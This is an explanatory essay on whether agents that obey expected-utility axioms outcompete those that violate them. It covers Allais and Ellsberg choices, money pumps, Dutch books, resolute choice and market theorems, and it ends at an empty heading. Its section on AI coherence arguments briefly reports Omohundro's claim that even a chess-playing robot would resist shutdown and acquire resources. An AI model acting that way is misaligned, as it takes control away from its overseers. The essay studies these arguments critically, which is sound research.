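# Do expected-utility agents outcompete agents who violate expected utility?

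## What would it mean for coherent agents to win?

Expected utility theory is the standard theory of choice under uncertainty in economics and philosophy. An expected-utility (EU) agent assigns every outcome a number, its utility, and ranks options by their probability-weighted average utility. Daniel Bernoulli proposed the idea in 1738 to explain why people will pay only a little to enter a coin-tossing game whose average prize is infinite. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern foundation by deriving the averaging rule from a few conditions on preferences, called axioms.

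People violate those axioms often and systematically. According to an old argument, anyone who does so will waste money or lose it to cleverer traders, and will eventually be displaced by agents who obey the axioms. To judge that argument, we need to specify who competes, what they compete for, and how the results of one period change each agent's standing in the next.

### The axioms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) introduces utility with three holidays. A traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, but this ranking doesn't show how strong her preferences are. To measure that, we can offer her a lottery that yields Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise. We raise the probability of Cardiff until she is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If she becomes indifferent at 3/4, and we give Amsterdam utility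 0 and Cardiff utility 1, then Bangkok has utility 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. The end points are arbitrary. If we give Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5 instead, Bangkok gets 4, and all her choices stay the same.

The method assumes that she values a lottery at its average utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that she does so if and only if her preferences satisfy four axioms.

- Completeness: of any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent.
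- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A for her, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged.

From here on, coherence means obeying these axioms. Continuity looks doubtful when one outcome is death, though people do accept a small risk of death for a small gain, as when they cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill. In most real decisions, the probabilities aren't given. Leonard Savage extended the theory to such cases in 1954, with axioms that yield both a utility function and personal probabilities. Under his version of independence, the sure-thing principle, a choice between two acts doesn't depend on states of the world where both have the same outcome.

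### Ways of breaking them

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known case against independence in 1953. In the version below, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure thing | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Near-sure gamble | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| 34-ticket bet | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |
| 33-ticket bet | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |

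Many people prefer the sure thing to the near-sure gamble, and also the 33-ticket bet to the 34-ticket bet. Within each pair, the last column is the same for both options, so under independence it should not affect the choice. Without that column, the two pairs are identical. Preferring the sure thing requires 0.34 u($2,400) to exceed 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.01 u($0), and preferring the 33-ticket bet requires the opposite, so no utility function is consistent with both preferences.

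*Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory* (Starmer, 2000) describes a similar pattern with different sums. Many people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80 percent chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20 percent chance of $4,000 to a 25 percent chance of $3,000, even though the second choice is the first with both chances divided by four.

One reply is that winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 is worse than simply winning nothing, because it brings regret. Counting that regret as part of the outcome removes the violation of expected utility. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the same move can make any choice consistent with expected utility. So the term "non-EU agent" is meaningful only relative to a fixed list of the outcomes the agent cares about. It means an agent whose choices can't be represented by any probability-weighted average of utilities over that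 list.

Rank-dependent utility, which John Quiggin proposed in 1982, accommodates Allais's choices without invoking regret. The agent distorts probabilities with a function π and gives each outcome a weight equal to π(chance of doing at least this well) minus π(chance of doing strictly better). When π is convex, the agent is pessimistic and gives the worse outcome of a fifty-fifty bet more than half the weight. Take π(p) = p^1.25 and let utility equal dollars. The agent then prefers the sure $2,400 to the near-sure gamble, which is worth about $2,395, but prefers the 33-ticket bet, worth about $625, to its rival, worth about $623. The extra 1% chance of winning nothing has a weight of 0.0125 in the first pair but only 0.0095 in the second.

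Models before Quiggin's distorted the probability of each outcome separately. Starmer explains that an agent who fits these models could choose x for certain over a lottery paying either x or slightly more. Quiggin's weights rule this out. They let an agent violate independence without ever preferring a stochastically dominated lottery, which matters for any argument about wasted resources.

The chances are known in Allais's problem but only partly known in Daniel Ellsberg's three-colour urn, from 1961. The urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Each winning bet pays $100. People typically prefer betting on red to betting on black, which would mean that they think red is more likely than black. They also prefer betting against red to betting against black, which would mean that they think red is less likely. No set of probabilities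 fits both choices. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) surveys experiments that found this dislike of unknown odds among students, actuaries, managers and trade union leaders. The dislike is not universal, and subjects in some studies favoured unknown odds when their chance of escaping a loss was small.

Two models of ambiguity aversion recur in the literature on competition. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler defined the maxmin model in 1989. A maxmin agent holds a set of probabilities and judges each bet by the worst of them. It values a bet on black as if the urn held no black balls, and a bet against black as if all sixty were black. The smooth model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, is less extreme. A smooth agent calculates the expected utility of a bet under each possible make-up of the urn, applies a concave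 function to each result, and averages the transformed values. The table shows how both agents value the bets when $100 has utility 1 and $0 has utility 0. The smooth agent in the table gives equal weight to "sixty black" and "sixty yellow" and uses the square root as its concave function.

| Bet | Maxmin value | Smooth value |
|---|---|---|
| On red | 0.333 | 0.577 |
| On black | 0 | 0.408 |
| Against red | 0.667 | 0.816 |
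| Against black | 0.333 | 0.789 |

Both columns reproduce Ellsberg's choices. With a straight line in place of the square root, the smooth agent would be an ordinary EU agent.

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa objected in 1961 that such preferences are inconsistent. Someone who prefers red to black, and "against red" to "against black", should presumably prefer a coin flip between the two favoured bets to a coin flip between the other two. But both coin flips give the same even chance of $100. The objection depends on the assumption that people treat a two-stage lottery as equivalent to the single lottery it works out to. In an experiment by Yoram Halevy that Machina and Siniscalchi report, subjects who did treat them as equivalent were typically indifferent to ambiguity, which fits Raiffa's argument.

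An agent can also violate expected utility by having cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. It might then pay for a series of swaps that returns it to where it began (a money pump). Experiments on "preference reversal" may show such cycles. Subjects choose a likely modest prize over a long shot at a large one, then name a higher selling price for the long shot. If those prices reflect what the bets are worth to them, their preferences are intransitive. Starmer judges that intransitivity explains part of the effect, and that the rest arises because people answer differently when asked for a price than when asked to choose.

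An agent with incomplete preferences cannot rank some pairs of options, even as equally good. For example, it may be unable to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. If it were indifferent, a small improvement to one option would make it prefer that option, but an agent that can't compare the two might still have no preference after the improvement. Theorists often model such an agent with several utility functions, where the agent prefers one option to another only when none of the functions disagrees.

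Time inconsistency is harder to classify, because the agent may obey all four axioms at every moment. Before he sails, Ulysses most wants to hear the sirens without being tied up and then go home, but he foresees that once he hears them he will want to stay. So he has the crew tie him to the mast. A man with steady preferences could have heard the sirens and gone home without that humiliation.

### Coherence, beliefs, goals and payoffs

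People who say rational agents win often conflate four things: obeying the axioms, having true beliefs, having a utility function whose pursuit keeps the agent in the competition, and maximizing material payoff, meaning the money, resources or offspring that determine which agents grow. Obeying the axioms doesn't guarantee any of the other three, because the axioms don't limit what an agent wants and they allow its probabilities to be badly wrong.

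Suppose a hermit owns 100 coins and wants to get rid of them, so her utility is minus the number she has left. She also believes that a fair coin has a 0.9 probability of landing heads. She can take one of two bets. In the first, she loses 40 coins if it lands heads, and in the second, she loses 60 if it lands tails. She expects to lose 36 coins on the first bet and 6 on the second, so she takes the first. At the true odds, the expected losses are 20 and 30, so her false belief leads her to choose the worse bet even by her own standard. Her preferences are still coherent, because they are complete, transitive and continuous and satisfy independence, even though they lead her toward owning nothing.

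A merchant who has Allais's preferences, accurate beliefs and an interest in money would soon be richer than an expected-utility agent with less accurate beliefs and a less lucrative goal. This would be little evidence about the value of coherence, because the differences in beliefs and goals could explain the gap. A fair test compares agents who share beliefs and goals and differ only in whether they obey the axioms. Such a test can be hard to arrange. For example, a maxmin agent has no single probability distribution that an expected-utility agent could share.

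### What selection requires

Selection, in markets as well as biology, requires that there be different types of agent, that each type's share of wealth or population depend on its results, and that the types persist long enough for the differences to add up. A government that equalized all fortunes every January would stop results from affecting shares of wealth. If everyone with cyclic preferences noticed the problem after one bad trade and changed their preferences, incoherence would disappear through learning, without incoherent people losing their share of wealth or population.

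The process takes three main forms. In a market, wealth moves from some traders to others, and those who gain it have more influence on later prices, even if nobody enters, leaves or changes their mind. In reproduction, types that leave more offspring become more common, provided that offspring resemble their parents. In copying or design, people imitate whoever seems to be doing well, or an engineer keeps the version of a program that scores better. Success means money in the first case, surviving offspring in the second and the approval of whoever is choosing in the third, and a disposition that leads to one need not lead to the others.

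Throughout, we measure success by share of total wealth. If a trader's wealth grows by 2 percent a year while the other traders' wealth grows by 3 percent, she keeps getting richer, but her share of the total shrinks towards zero.

### Why the average logarithm matters

Wealth and populations grow by multiplication, so a simple average understates the effect of bad periods. Suppose a gamble on one's entire wealth multiplies it by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal chance. The mean factor is 1.05, an apparent gain of 5 percent a period. But a win and a loss, in either order, turn $100 into $90. Over two periods the four equally likely results are $225, $90, $90 and $36. Their mean is $110.25, but three of the four are losses.

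After T periods, wealth is the starting sum times the product of T random factors. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the logarithm of total growth, divided by T, is the average of the factors' logarithms. If the factors are independent and have the same distribution, then by the law of large numbers this average converges to the expected logarithm of a single factor, which is the long-run growth rate. Here it is ½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6, or about −0.053, which corresponds to a factor of √0.9 ≈ 0.949, so wealth typically shrinks by about 5 percent a period. After a hundred periods, the mean outcome from $100 is around $13,000 and the median is about 52 cents. Roughly one player in seven finishes ahead, and the mean is high because a few players make vast fortunes.

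The same reasoning applies to long-run shares of wealth. Each period, the logarithm of the ratio between two fortunes grows by the difference between their growth rates, so the fortune with the higher rate eventually makes up almost all of their combined wealth. This result depends on each draw affecting the whole fortune. If each animal in a large population faces its own draw instead, good and bad luck cancel out within every generation, and the population grows by nearly the full 5 percent.

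Suppose several agents, all with true beliefs, are offered the gamble in every period. An EU agent whose utility equals its wealth always accepts, because accepting has the highest expected payoff, and its share of total wealth goes to zero when it competes with any agent that declines. An EU agent with logarithmic utility declines. Collins, in *Ergodicity economics*, calculates its utility as 4.55 for the gamble and 4.61 for keeping $100. (If it could choose to stake only part of its wealth, it would use a policy known as Kelly betting, staking a quarter and growing by about 0.6 percent a period.) The pessimistic rank-dependent agent described earlier, with π(p) = p^1.25 and utility equal to dollars, values the gamble at about $98 and also declines.

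So a non-EU agent can drive out an EU agent that has the same beliefs and the same utility for money. Its advantage comes from caution, which the logarithmic agent achieves without violating any axiom. The agent that accepts every gamble hasn't made a mistake by its own standard. It wanted the highest expected wealth, which here means a small chance of an enormous fortune. A money pump is a different kind of loss because its victim is certain to end up with less of what it wanted.

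## Why might incoherent agents lose resources?

The argument that agents who violate expected utility lose ground has four premises.

1. Such an agent will accept some series of offers that leaves it surely worse off.
2. Offers of that kind actually come along.
3. What the agent loses by accepting them is what selection counts, such as money, food or offspring.
4. Nothing corrects the loss or outweighs it.

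If all four hold, the agent's share of wealth or population shrinks, and coherent agents take its place.

Versions of the argument are common in writing about AI. Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, claimed that self-improving systems will converge on an architecture based on von Neumann's economics. He presented the expected utility theorem as following "from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms", where a vulnerability is a way for a system to lose resources and get nothing in return. Omohundro (2008) built on this to argue that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off and try to acquire resources, unless its makers designed it very carefully. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), a popular exposition, describes a large family of theorems that each link avoiding some self-defeating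 behaviour to some kind of consistency.

John Wentworth later proposed looking for "selection theorems", which would describe the agents that selection favours across a broad class of environments. A coherence theorem could supply half of such a result by showing that agents that waste no resources act like expected-utility maximizers. The other half would be that evolution or a training procedure eliminates agents that waste resources.

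### Going round in circles

Suppose a collector prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and would pay 1 coin to swap any item for one she prefers. She holds C. A dealer swaps it for B, then B for A, then A for C, charging 1 coin each time. She now has what she started with and 3 coins fewer. If her preferences stay the same as she gets poorer, the dealer can take 300 coins from her by repeating the cycle a hundred times.

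Agents with cyclic preferences can waste resources even when no one is trading with them. Yudkowsky credits Omohundro with the example of someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and so wastes a lot of time on taxi rides.

Foresight helps the collector somewhat. Suppose the dealer announces all three offers in advance and will leave as soon as she refuses one. She knows that if she gets A, she will swap it for C. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with C and 3 coins down, while refusing it would leave her with B and 1 coin down. She prefers B to C, so she plans to refuse. She accepts only the first offer and gets B at a price she was willing to pay.

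But a different arrangement catches her despite her foresight. Now she holds A, and the dealer gives her three choices in turn:

- pay 1 coin to keep A and stop, or go on;
- take B and stop, or go on;
- take C, or take A, at no charge.

At the last stage, she would choose C over A. At the second stage, continuing would therefore get her C, so she would take B. At the first stage, continuing would get her B, and she prefers A minus a coin to B, so she pays. She could have had A for free by continuing twice and then choosing it, but she would have had to choose A over C at the last stage, against her preference.

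### Dutch books

A similar argument applies to beliefs. Suppose a woman gives heads a probability of 0.6 and tails 0.7, and will buy or sell a bet that pays $1 on either outcome at a price in dollars equal to its probability. She pays $1.30 for bets on both and collects $1 however the coin lands. If her probabilities added up to 0.9 instead, a trader could buy both bets from her for 90 cents and collect $1.

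Yudkowsky extends the argument to conditional probability. Suppose an agent values a ticket that pays $1 if it rains at 60 cents. She values a second ticket at 70 cents, which pays $1 if rain stops a match and is refunded if it stays dry. A third ticket that pays $1 if it rains and the match stops should then be worth 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 cents, but she prices it at 20 cents. A trader sells her ten of each of the first two tickets and buys ten of the third from her, taking in a net $11. If it stays dry, he refunds $7 and keeps $4. If it rains, he keeps $1 whether or not the match stops.

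These arguments assume that the agent buys and sells at the same price. Yudkowsky grants that this is unwise in real life, where someone who is keen to trade may know something you don't, and treats it as shorthand for a longer argument. Still, the assumption matters for ambiguity aversion. A maxmin agent whose utility equals dollars, facing Ellsberg's urn, will pay nothing for a $100 bet on black and at most $33 for a $100 bet against black. It would sell them for no less than $67 and $100, respectively. No combination of trades at these prices guarantees the agent a loss.

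The agent can miss a sure gain, though. If it considers the two bets one at a time, at prices of $10 and $40, it rejects both, even though together they cost $50 and pay $100. It would buy both if it valued them as a package. Selection depends on each agent's share of total resources, so if competitors take the gain, missing it can set the agent back as much as a loss does.

Dutch books have the more basic limitation that they constrain only degrees of belief, as the philosopher Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT) points out in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Someone who makes Allais's choices can have coherent probabilities and still violate independence, so we need a different argument against her.

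### A pump for Allais's choices

Yudkowsky gives an example of how incoherent preferences can lose money. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. In his example, a person with these preferences has a switch set to A, and someone is about to flip a coin. Heads pays nothing. Tails pays $1 million if the switch is at A, or gives a 90 percent chance of $5 million if it is at B. Before the flip, she is choosing between a 50 percent chance of $1 million and a 45 percent chance of $5 million, so she pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, she is choosing between a certain $1 million and a 90 percent chance of $5 million, so she pays another penny to move it back to A. She ends up a penny worse off on heads and two pennies worse off on tails than if she had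 left the switch alone.

The pessimistic rank-dependent agent from the previous section, with π(p) = p^1.25 and utility equal to dollars, doesn't make this switch, because under that formula dividing every chance of winning by the same number never changes its ranking. But it can still lose money in the original ticket problem. Suppose it owns the near-sure gamble, which it values at about $2,395, and pays $2 to swap it for the sure $2,400. The dealer then draws a ticket and announces only whether its number is above 34. If the number is 34 or lower, the gamble has become a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500, which the agent now values at about $2,408, so it pays another $2 to swap back.

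| Ticket drawn | Result if it never swaps | Result after the dealer's offers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | −$4 |
| 2–34 | $2,500 | $2,496 |
| 35–100 | $2,400 | $2,398 |

An agent that looks ahead won't pay the first $2, because it knows it would swap back. It keeps the gamble even though it would rather have the sure thing. The dealer can exploit this too. He gives the agent the sure $2,400 and says that, if the ticket turns out to be 34 or lower, he will offer to exchange the money for the gamble for free. The agent knows it would accept, so it effectively holds the near-sure gamble again, which it values at $2,395. It will therefore pay him $3 to promise not to make the offer. It ends up with $2,397, when it could have kept the full $2,400 by refusing the exchange.

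### Keeping to a plan

These pumps depend on the agent assessing its remaining options at each stage without regard to the risks it has already run. Mark Machina argued in 1989 that this is the wrong way to model someone who violates independence. For such a person, the value of one part of a lottery depends on the other parts, including risks she has already run. He gives the example of a mother with one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather flip a coin than hand it to either of them. She flips, and her daughter wins. Her son points out that she prefers flipping a coin to giving his sister the treat outright, and asks for another flip. She refuses, telling him that he has already had his chance.

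Edward McClennen defended a related policy he called resolute choice. The agent picks the best overall plan at the start and carries it out. In the ticket problem, it takes the sure $2,400 and turns down the free exchange, so it has no reason to buy the dealer's promise. This works in general for rank-dependent agents who know what offers are coming. As we saw earlier, an agent who ranks lotteries with Quiggin's weights never prefers a stochastically dominated one, so if it ranks whole plans this way, it won't choose a plan that does worse than another on every ticket. If it also keeps to its plan, the argument's first premise is false for that agent.

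Under this defence, the agent has to refuse the exchange when the dealer announces a low ticket, even though a fresh assessment would make the exchange worth $8 to it. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who defends the axioms with money pumps, objects that a resolute agent may have to act against its own preferences at the moment of choice. Machina can reply that there is no conflict, because the agent's preferences still take account of the $2,400 it would have won on the higher tickets. But then the agent has to remember what those tickets would have paid, and two agents with the same tastes and options may choose differently because they have different pasts.

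The agent's choice also depends on when its plan begins. If it plans before the draw, it refuses the exchange, but if it first hears of the problem after the announcement, it accepts. Offers it didn't foresee cause a similar difficulty. It could work out what it would have planned if it had known about them, but this takes more reasoning each time, and different starting points may give different answers. An expected-utility agent that updates its probabilities in the standard way avoids these problems, because its best plan at the start is also what it will want to do at every later stage. So a coherent agent may need less memory and self-control, even where an incoherent agent needn't lose money.

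### Options that the agent cannot rank

The argument against incomplete preferences is weaker still. Thornley describes someone who can't rank a Fabergé egg against her long-lost wedding album, even with a dollar added to the egg. Suppose she has the egg and a dollar. A dealer offers her the album for both, then the egg alone for the album. She has no preference against either trade. If she makes both, she ends up with the egg but without the dollar.

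Ruth Chang suggested this type of pump in 1997, and Gustafsson discusses it in a 2022 book that gives money-pump arguments for all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Unlike in the pump for cyclic preferences, the agent is not compelled to accept the trades. If she decides each trade by flipping a coin, she loses the dollar a quarter of the time. If the offers were frequent, her losses would be large enough for selection to act on.

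Thornley's remedy is for the agent never to choose an option she considers worse than one she has already turned down. If she has turned down the egg and a dollar, she won't accept the egg alone, so she keeps the album. The rule protects her against every pump of this kind. Thornley also argues that it never makes her act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming, and she can reason backwards from the last one.

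To see why, suppose she turns down X and then chooses between Y and Z. With foresight, she wouldn't have turned down X if both were worse, so at least one of them, say Y, isn't worse than X. The rule therefore allows Y, and it could conflict with her preferences only if it forbade Z while she preferred Z to Y. But the rule forbids Z only if she prefers X to Z. She would then prefer X to Z and Z to Y, and so X to Y, which contradicts the assumption that Y isn't worse than X.

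Gustafsson rules out such policies by assuming that what an agent may rationally choose at any point depends only on the options that remain. He calls this decision-tree separability. Under this assumption, once she holds the album, she may trade it for the egg, however she got it. The assumption is open to dispute as a principle of rationality, and Machina and McClennen reject it. It correctly predicts the behavior of real agents only if they can't remember or don't use what they remember.

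The dispute also affects the other axioms. Thornley notes that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. If an agent can safely have incomplete preferences, those arguments don't apply to it.

### Is there a theorem?

Thornley reviewed the results that people cite as coherence theorems and found none stating that any agent who can't be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy.

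| Result | What it shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms can be represented by expected utility | Any mention of losses |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | Any mention of losses or preferences |
| Dutch book arguments | Beliefs that break the rules of probability allow a sure loss | Any limit on preferences |
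| Complete class theorem | A policy that nothing dominates maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities | A reason for preferences to be complete and transitive, which the theorem assumes |

He also finds gaps in Omohundro's derivation. Omohundro overlooks continuity and completeness, and overlooking completeness leads him to confuse preferences that have no cycles with transitive preferences. He describes his treatment of risk as a simpler variant of a 1987 paper by Green, but Green assumed every axiom except independence and claimed only "a qualified bolstering" of the case for independence.

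Yudkowsky believes the real argument for expected utility is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. But avoiding domination within each problem doesn't guarantee consistency between problems, as Allais's tickets show. Choosing the sure $2,400 maximizes expected dollars for someone who gives ticket 1 a 2 percent chance and tickets 2–34 a combined 33 percent chance. Choosing the 33-ticket bet maximizes expected dollars at the true odds, where ticket 1 has a 1 percent chance. Neither choice is dominated, and each is consistent with maximizing expected utility, but under different probabilities.

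A weaker result is easy to prove. If an agent can say how much it would pay to move from any situation to any other, and no series of moves brings it back to its starting point at a net cost, then it has no cycle in which it would pay for every step. One could fairly call this a coherence theorem, and some of the disagreement is over that label. But it rules out only cycles, and it assumes completeness by requiring a price for every pair. Many coherence arguments also assume that the agent has no internal state, such as a memory. Wentworth thinks hidden assumptions like these are the main reason the existing theorems fail for real agents, especially people.

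### What counts as a loss?

So far we have assumed that the collector doesn't enjoy going in circles. Rohin Shah points out in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to every history in which the agent does exactly what it in fact does and 0 to all others. By this standard, even a creature that lies on the ground and twitches is a perfect maximizer. Shah was disputing the idea that coherent AI systems must pursue goals in the ordinary, worrying sense, but his objection applies here too. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts his reasoning as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

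*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace 2021) illustrates the objection with a round trip to Paris. A traveler who pays to fly there and then pays to fly home ends up where she started with less money, but she hasn't been money-pumped, because she wanted to visit Paris and come back. If we allow preferences over whole histories like this, no series of trades proves that an agent is incoherent.

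Grace has two replies. First, coherence may make some behaviour more likely without making any behaviour impossible. Second, the parts of an agent that produce its choices can conflict, even when an observer could explain away the result. In her example, an assistant program agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for no more than it could have had for $5. The program may have wanted exactly that sequence, but if it prefers more money and better memberships and merely weighs them inconsistently from one choice to the next, it has a reason to change.

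She expects such changes to be modest. A creature that will trade one red ball for anything from ten to fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to develop an unrelated desire, such as wanting to ride dolphins. This reply works only for agents with the right kind of preferences. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that the arguments apply only to creatures whose choices might thwart their own preferences.

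To compare agents in a competition, we can define success independently of what they want. A collector with cyclic preferences pays 3 coins a cycle, and so does one who simply loves swapping. If selection depends on coins, both do equally badly, though only the first violates an axiom. Some defenders of the coherence argument reply to Shah that a training process which scores later results would remove a taste for running in circles, however consistent that taste was. This is a good reply, but it means that selection acts against wasting whatever it is based on, so it would also remove coherent agents who waste it, such as the hermit who wanted to get rid of her coins.

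The claim that incoherent agents lose out is meaningful only if we specify the resources and treat holdings of them as the outcomes. In Yudkowsky's example, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 1 orange and 5 apples, which is 3 fewer apples than she started with, so she has lost resources however much she values oranges. No single exchange rate between apples and oranges could explain all her trades.

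### From losses to lost ground

Grace identifies three ways such losses could make the world more coherent: agents have an incentive to reform themselves, the people or processes that produce agents have an incentive to make them more coherent, and coherent agents may have an advantage in competition. She works out only self-reform in detail, and says she expects the other two to be similar but hasn't thought them through.

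Self-reform can undermine the competitive route by making the fourth premise false. Grace says she doesn't know how strong any of these forces are. People still make Allais's choices, so hundreds of thousands of years have evidently not been enough to make humans coherent.

An incoherent agent's other advantages can also outweigh its losses. In the earlier gamble on one's entire wealth, the pessimistic agent declines, while an expected-utility agent that maximizes expected dollars always accepts. Suppose a dealer also uses a money pump to take 1 percent of the pessimist's wealth each period. After a hundred periods, the pessimist has about $37 of its original $100, while the expected-utility agent's median wealth is 52 cents. The dealer would have to take more than 5 percent a period to cancel the pessimist's advantage. A more cautious expected-utility agent, such as one with logarithmic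 utility, would do better than both.

*Agency and Coherence*, a short essay that its author labels "spitballing", imagines how selection pressure toward coherence might grow. It starts with replicators that have random reflexes for changing their surroundings. Some change one situation into another and then back again. Others never undo their own changes, so they more often reach situations that help them reproduce, and they spread. At this stage, situations that put incoherent replicators at a disadvantage arise only by chance. Once coherent agents are common, they seek out incoherent ones to exploit, which increases the pressure.

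A commenter on the essay notes that coherence may slow an agent down. Suppose a coherent agent needs one unit of time for each step of a task, while a rival needs only 0.99 but makes a mistake on 1 percent of steps. The rival completes 68 steps without a mistake slightly more than half the time (0.99^68 ≈ 0.505), so it wins most races of up to 68 steps. The commenter concedes that this calculation no longer holds once coherent agents are around to exploit the mistakes. But those agents would have to evolve first, and once there were many of them, they would compete with each other for the same victims.

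## Does competition protect agents who could be exploited?

The dealer in the earlier example could charge the collector 1 coin a swap because she had no one else to trade with. Suppose a second dealer opens next door, and handling a swap costs each dealer 0.05 coins. They undercut each other until the fee is close to 0.05, so a full cycle costs the collector about 0.15 coins instead of 3. Neither dealer profits from her, so neither has a reason to seek her out.

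She still repeats the same cycle of trades, though. Competition limits what she pays for each swap but not how many swaps she makes. If she can trade as fast as she likes, she may complete twenty cycles in the time one used to take and still lose 3 coins. The money then covers handling costs instead of becoming a dealer's profit.

Undercutting also protects buyers only if they can tell which offer is better. *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson 2018) summarizes models of buyers who misjudge offers at random. If their errors follow a bell curve, raising the number of sellers from ten to a million cuts the markup over cost by only about two-thirds.

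Competition can remove a dealer's reason to run a money pump, as well as reduce what the pump costs the agent. The dealer who exploited the Allais preferences earned $2 by swapping the near-sure gamble for $2,400, and another $2 by swapping back if the ticket was 34 or lower. His profit was certain, but it averaged only $2.68. The gamble pays $2,409 on average, so he could have made the first swap, kept the gamble and earned an average of $11. A dealer who cares about average profit would therefore skip the second swap. Several such dealers would bid against each other until the agent could sell its gamble for nearly $2,409, a fair price that a cautious expected-utility agent might also accept.

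### A theorem about changing tastes

Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, proved that a competitive equilibrium contains no Dutch books against consumers whose tastes change over time. They define a Dutch book as any series of trades that strictly reduces what a consumer started with.

Laibson illustrates the problem with a man called Naif, who lives for three days. His utility each day is the logarithm of what he consumes that day, and he always gives later days half the weight of the present one. On day one, he therefore cares equally about days two and three. He expects to feel the same way on day two, but by then he will care twice as much about day two as about day three. He starts with 3 units of consumption for day one, 2 for day two and 1 for day three.

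| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting endowment | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| One trader, after first trade | 2.91 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 5.83 |
| One trader, after second trade | 2.91 | 1.84 | 0.92 | 5.67 |
| Competing traders, after first trade | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Competing traders, after second trade | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

A trader with no rivals first offers Naif equal amounts for days two and three and keeps 0.17 units, which Naif finds just acceptable. On day two, Naif wants more now and less tomorrow, so the trader sells him that and keeps another 0.16. Naif ends up with less on all three days. If Naif had foreseen that his preferences would change, the trader could not have made a profit, because Naif already owned the split between days two and three that he would want on day two.

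When traders compete, claims on different days trade one for one. Naif trades a claim to half a unit on day two for a claim to half a unit on day three, reverses the trade the next day at the same price, and ends up where he began.

*Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) sets out the theorem's conditions for a three-period economy. Any number of consumers trade claims to consumption in each period, at prices that everyone knows and that don't change from one period to the next. A consumer's tastes can change between periods, but they must be time-separable, meaning that her utility is a sum of terms, one for each period's consumption. Each term must rise with consumption at a diminishing rate. Her beliefs about her own future behaviour can be as wrong as Naif's.

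No Dutch book can occur, because it would require a consumer to throw wealth away, and none of her selves will. Each trade exchanges claims of equal market value, so trading never reduces the value of what she owns. If she ended up with less in some period and no more in any other, her consumption would have cost less than her endowment was worth, so she must have discarded the difference. Her last self won't do that, because it wants to consume as much as possible, and neither will the self before it. Her first self could gain from discarding wealth only if a poorer successor would leave more for some later period. With time-separable tastes, a poorer successor consumes less in both remaining periods, so the first self has no reason to discard wealth.

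Selden and Wei report an example, constructed by Laibson and Yariv themselves, in which that last step fails. On day one, a woman cares only about her consumption on day three, c₃. On day two, she maximizes ln(c₁ + αc₂ + c₃) + c₂, which is not time-separable. She has 1 unit of wealth, α = ½, and consumption costs 1 per unit on every day. If she keeps all her wealth until day two, she will consume it all that day. If she destroys half of it on day one, she will save the rest for day three. Her best choice on day one is therefore to destroy half her wealth, even though she predicts her future behaviour correctly and nobody else is exploiting her.

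Conditions other than time-separability also rule out Dutch books. Selden and Wei identify a class of preferences for which a consumer with changing tastes consumes exactly what someone with stable tastes would, at any prices. Naif's preferences are in this class, and he consumes the same amounts as a consistent man who gives the three days weights of 1, ⅔ and ⅓. In a competitive market, selection based on wealth can't separate the two men, because they always spend and save the same amounts. Similarly, Kocherlakota (2001) argues in *Looking for Evidence of Time-Inconsistent Preferences in Asset Market Data* that arbitrage links the prices of assets that people can resell, whatever tastes the owners have, so one can't tell from those prices whether the owners are consistent.

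Trading costs bring back some of the danger of exploitation. In an earlier version of their paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that with such costs, Dutch books are plausible only when agents have inaccurate beliefs about their own future behaviour. If each trade costs Naif 0.05 units, he still makes both trades and ends up 0.1 units poorer, with nothing gained in return. Someone with the same changing tastes who foresaw the second trade would not pay for the first, and so would lose nothing. Naif loses because he is wrong about what he will do later.

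### Losing out without a Dutch book

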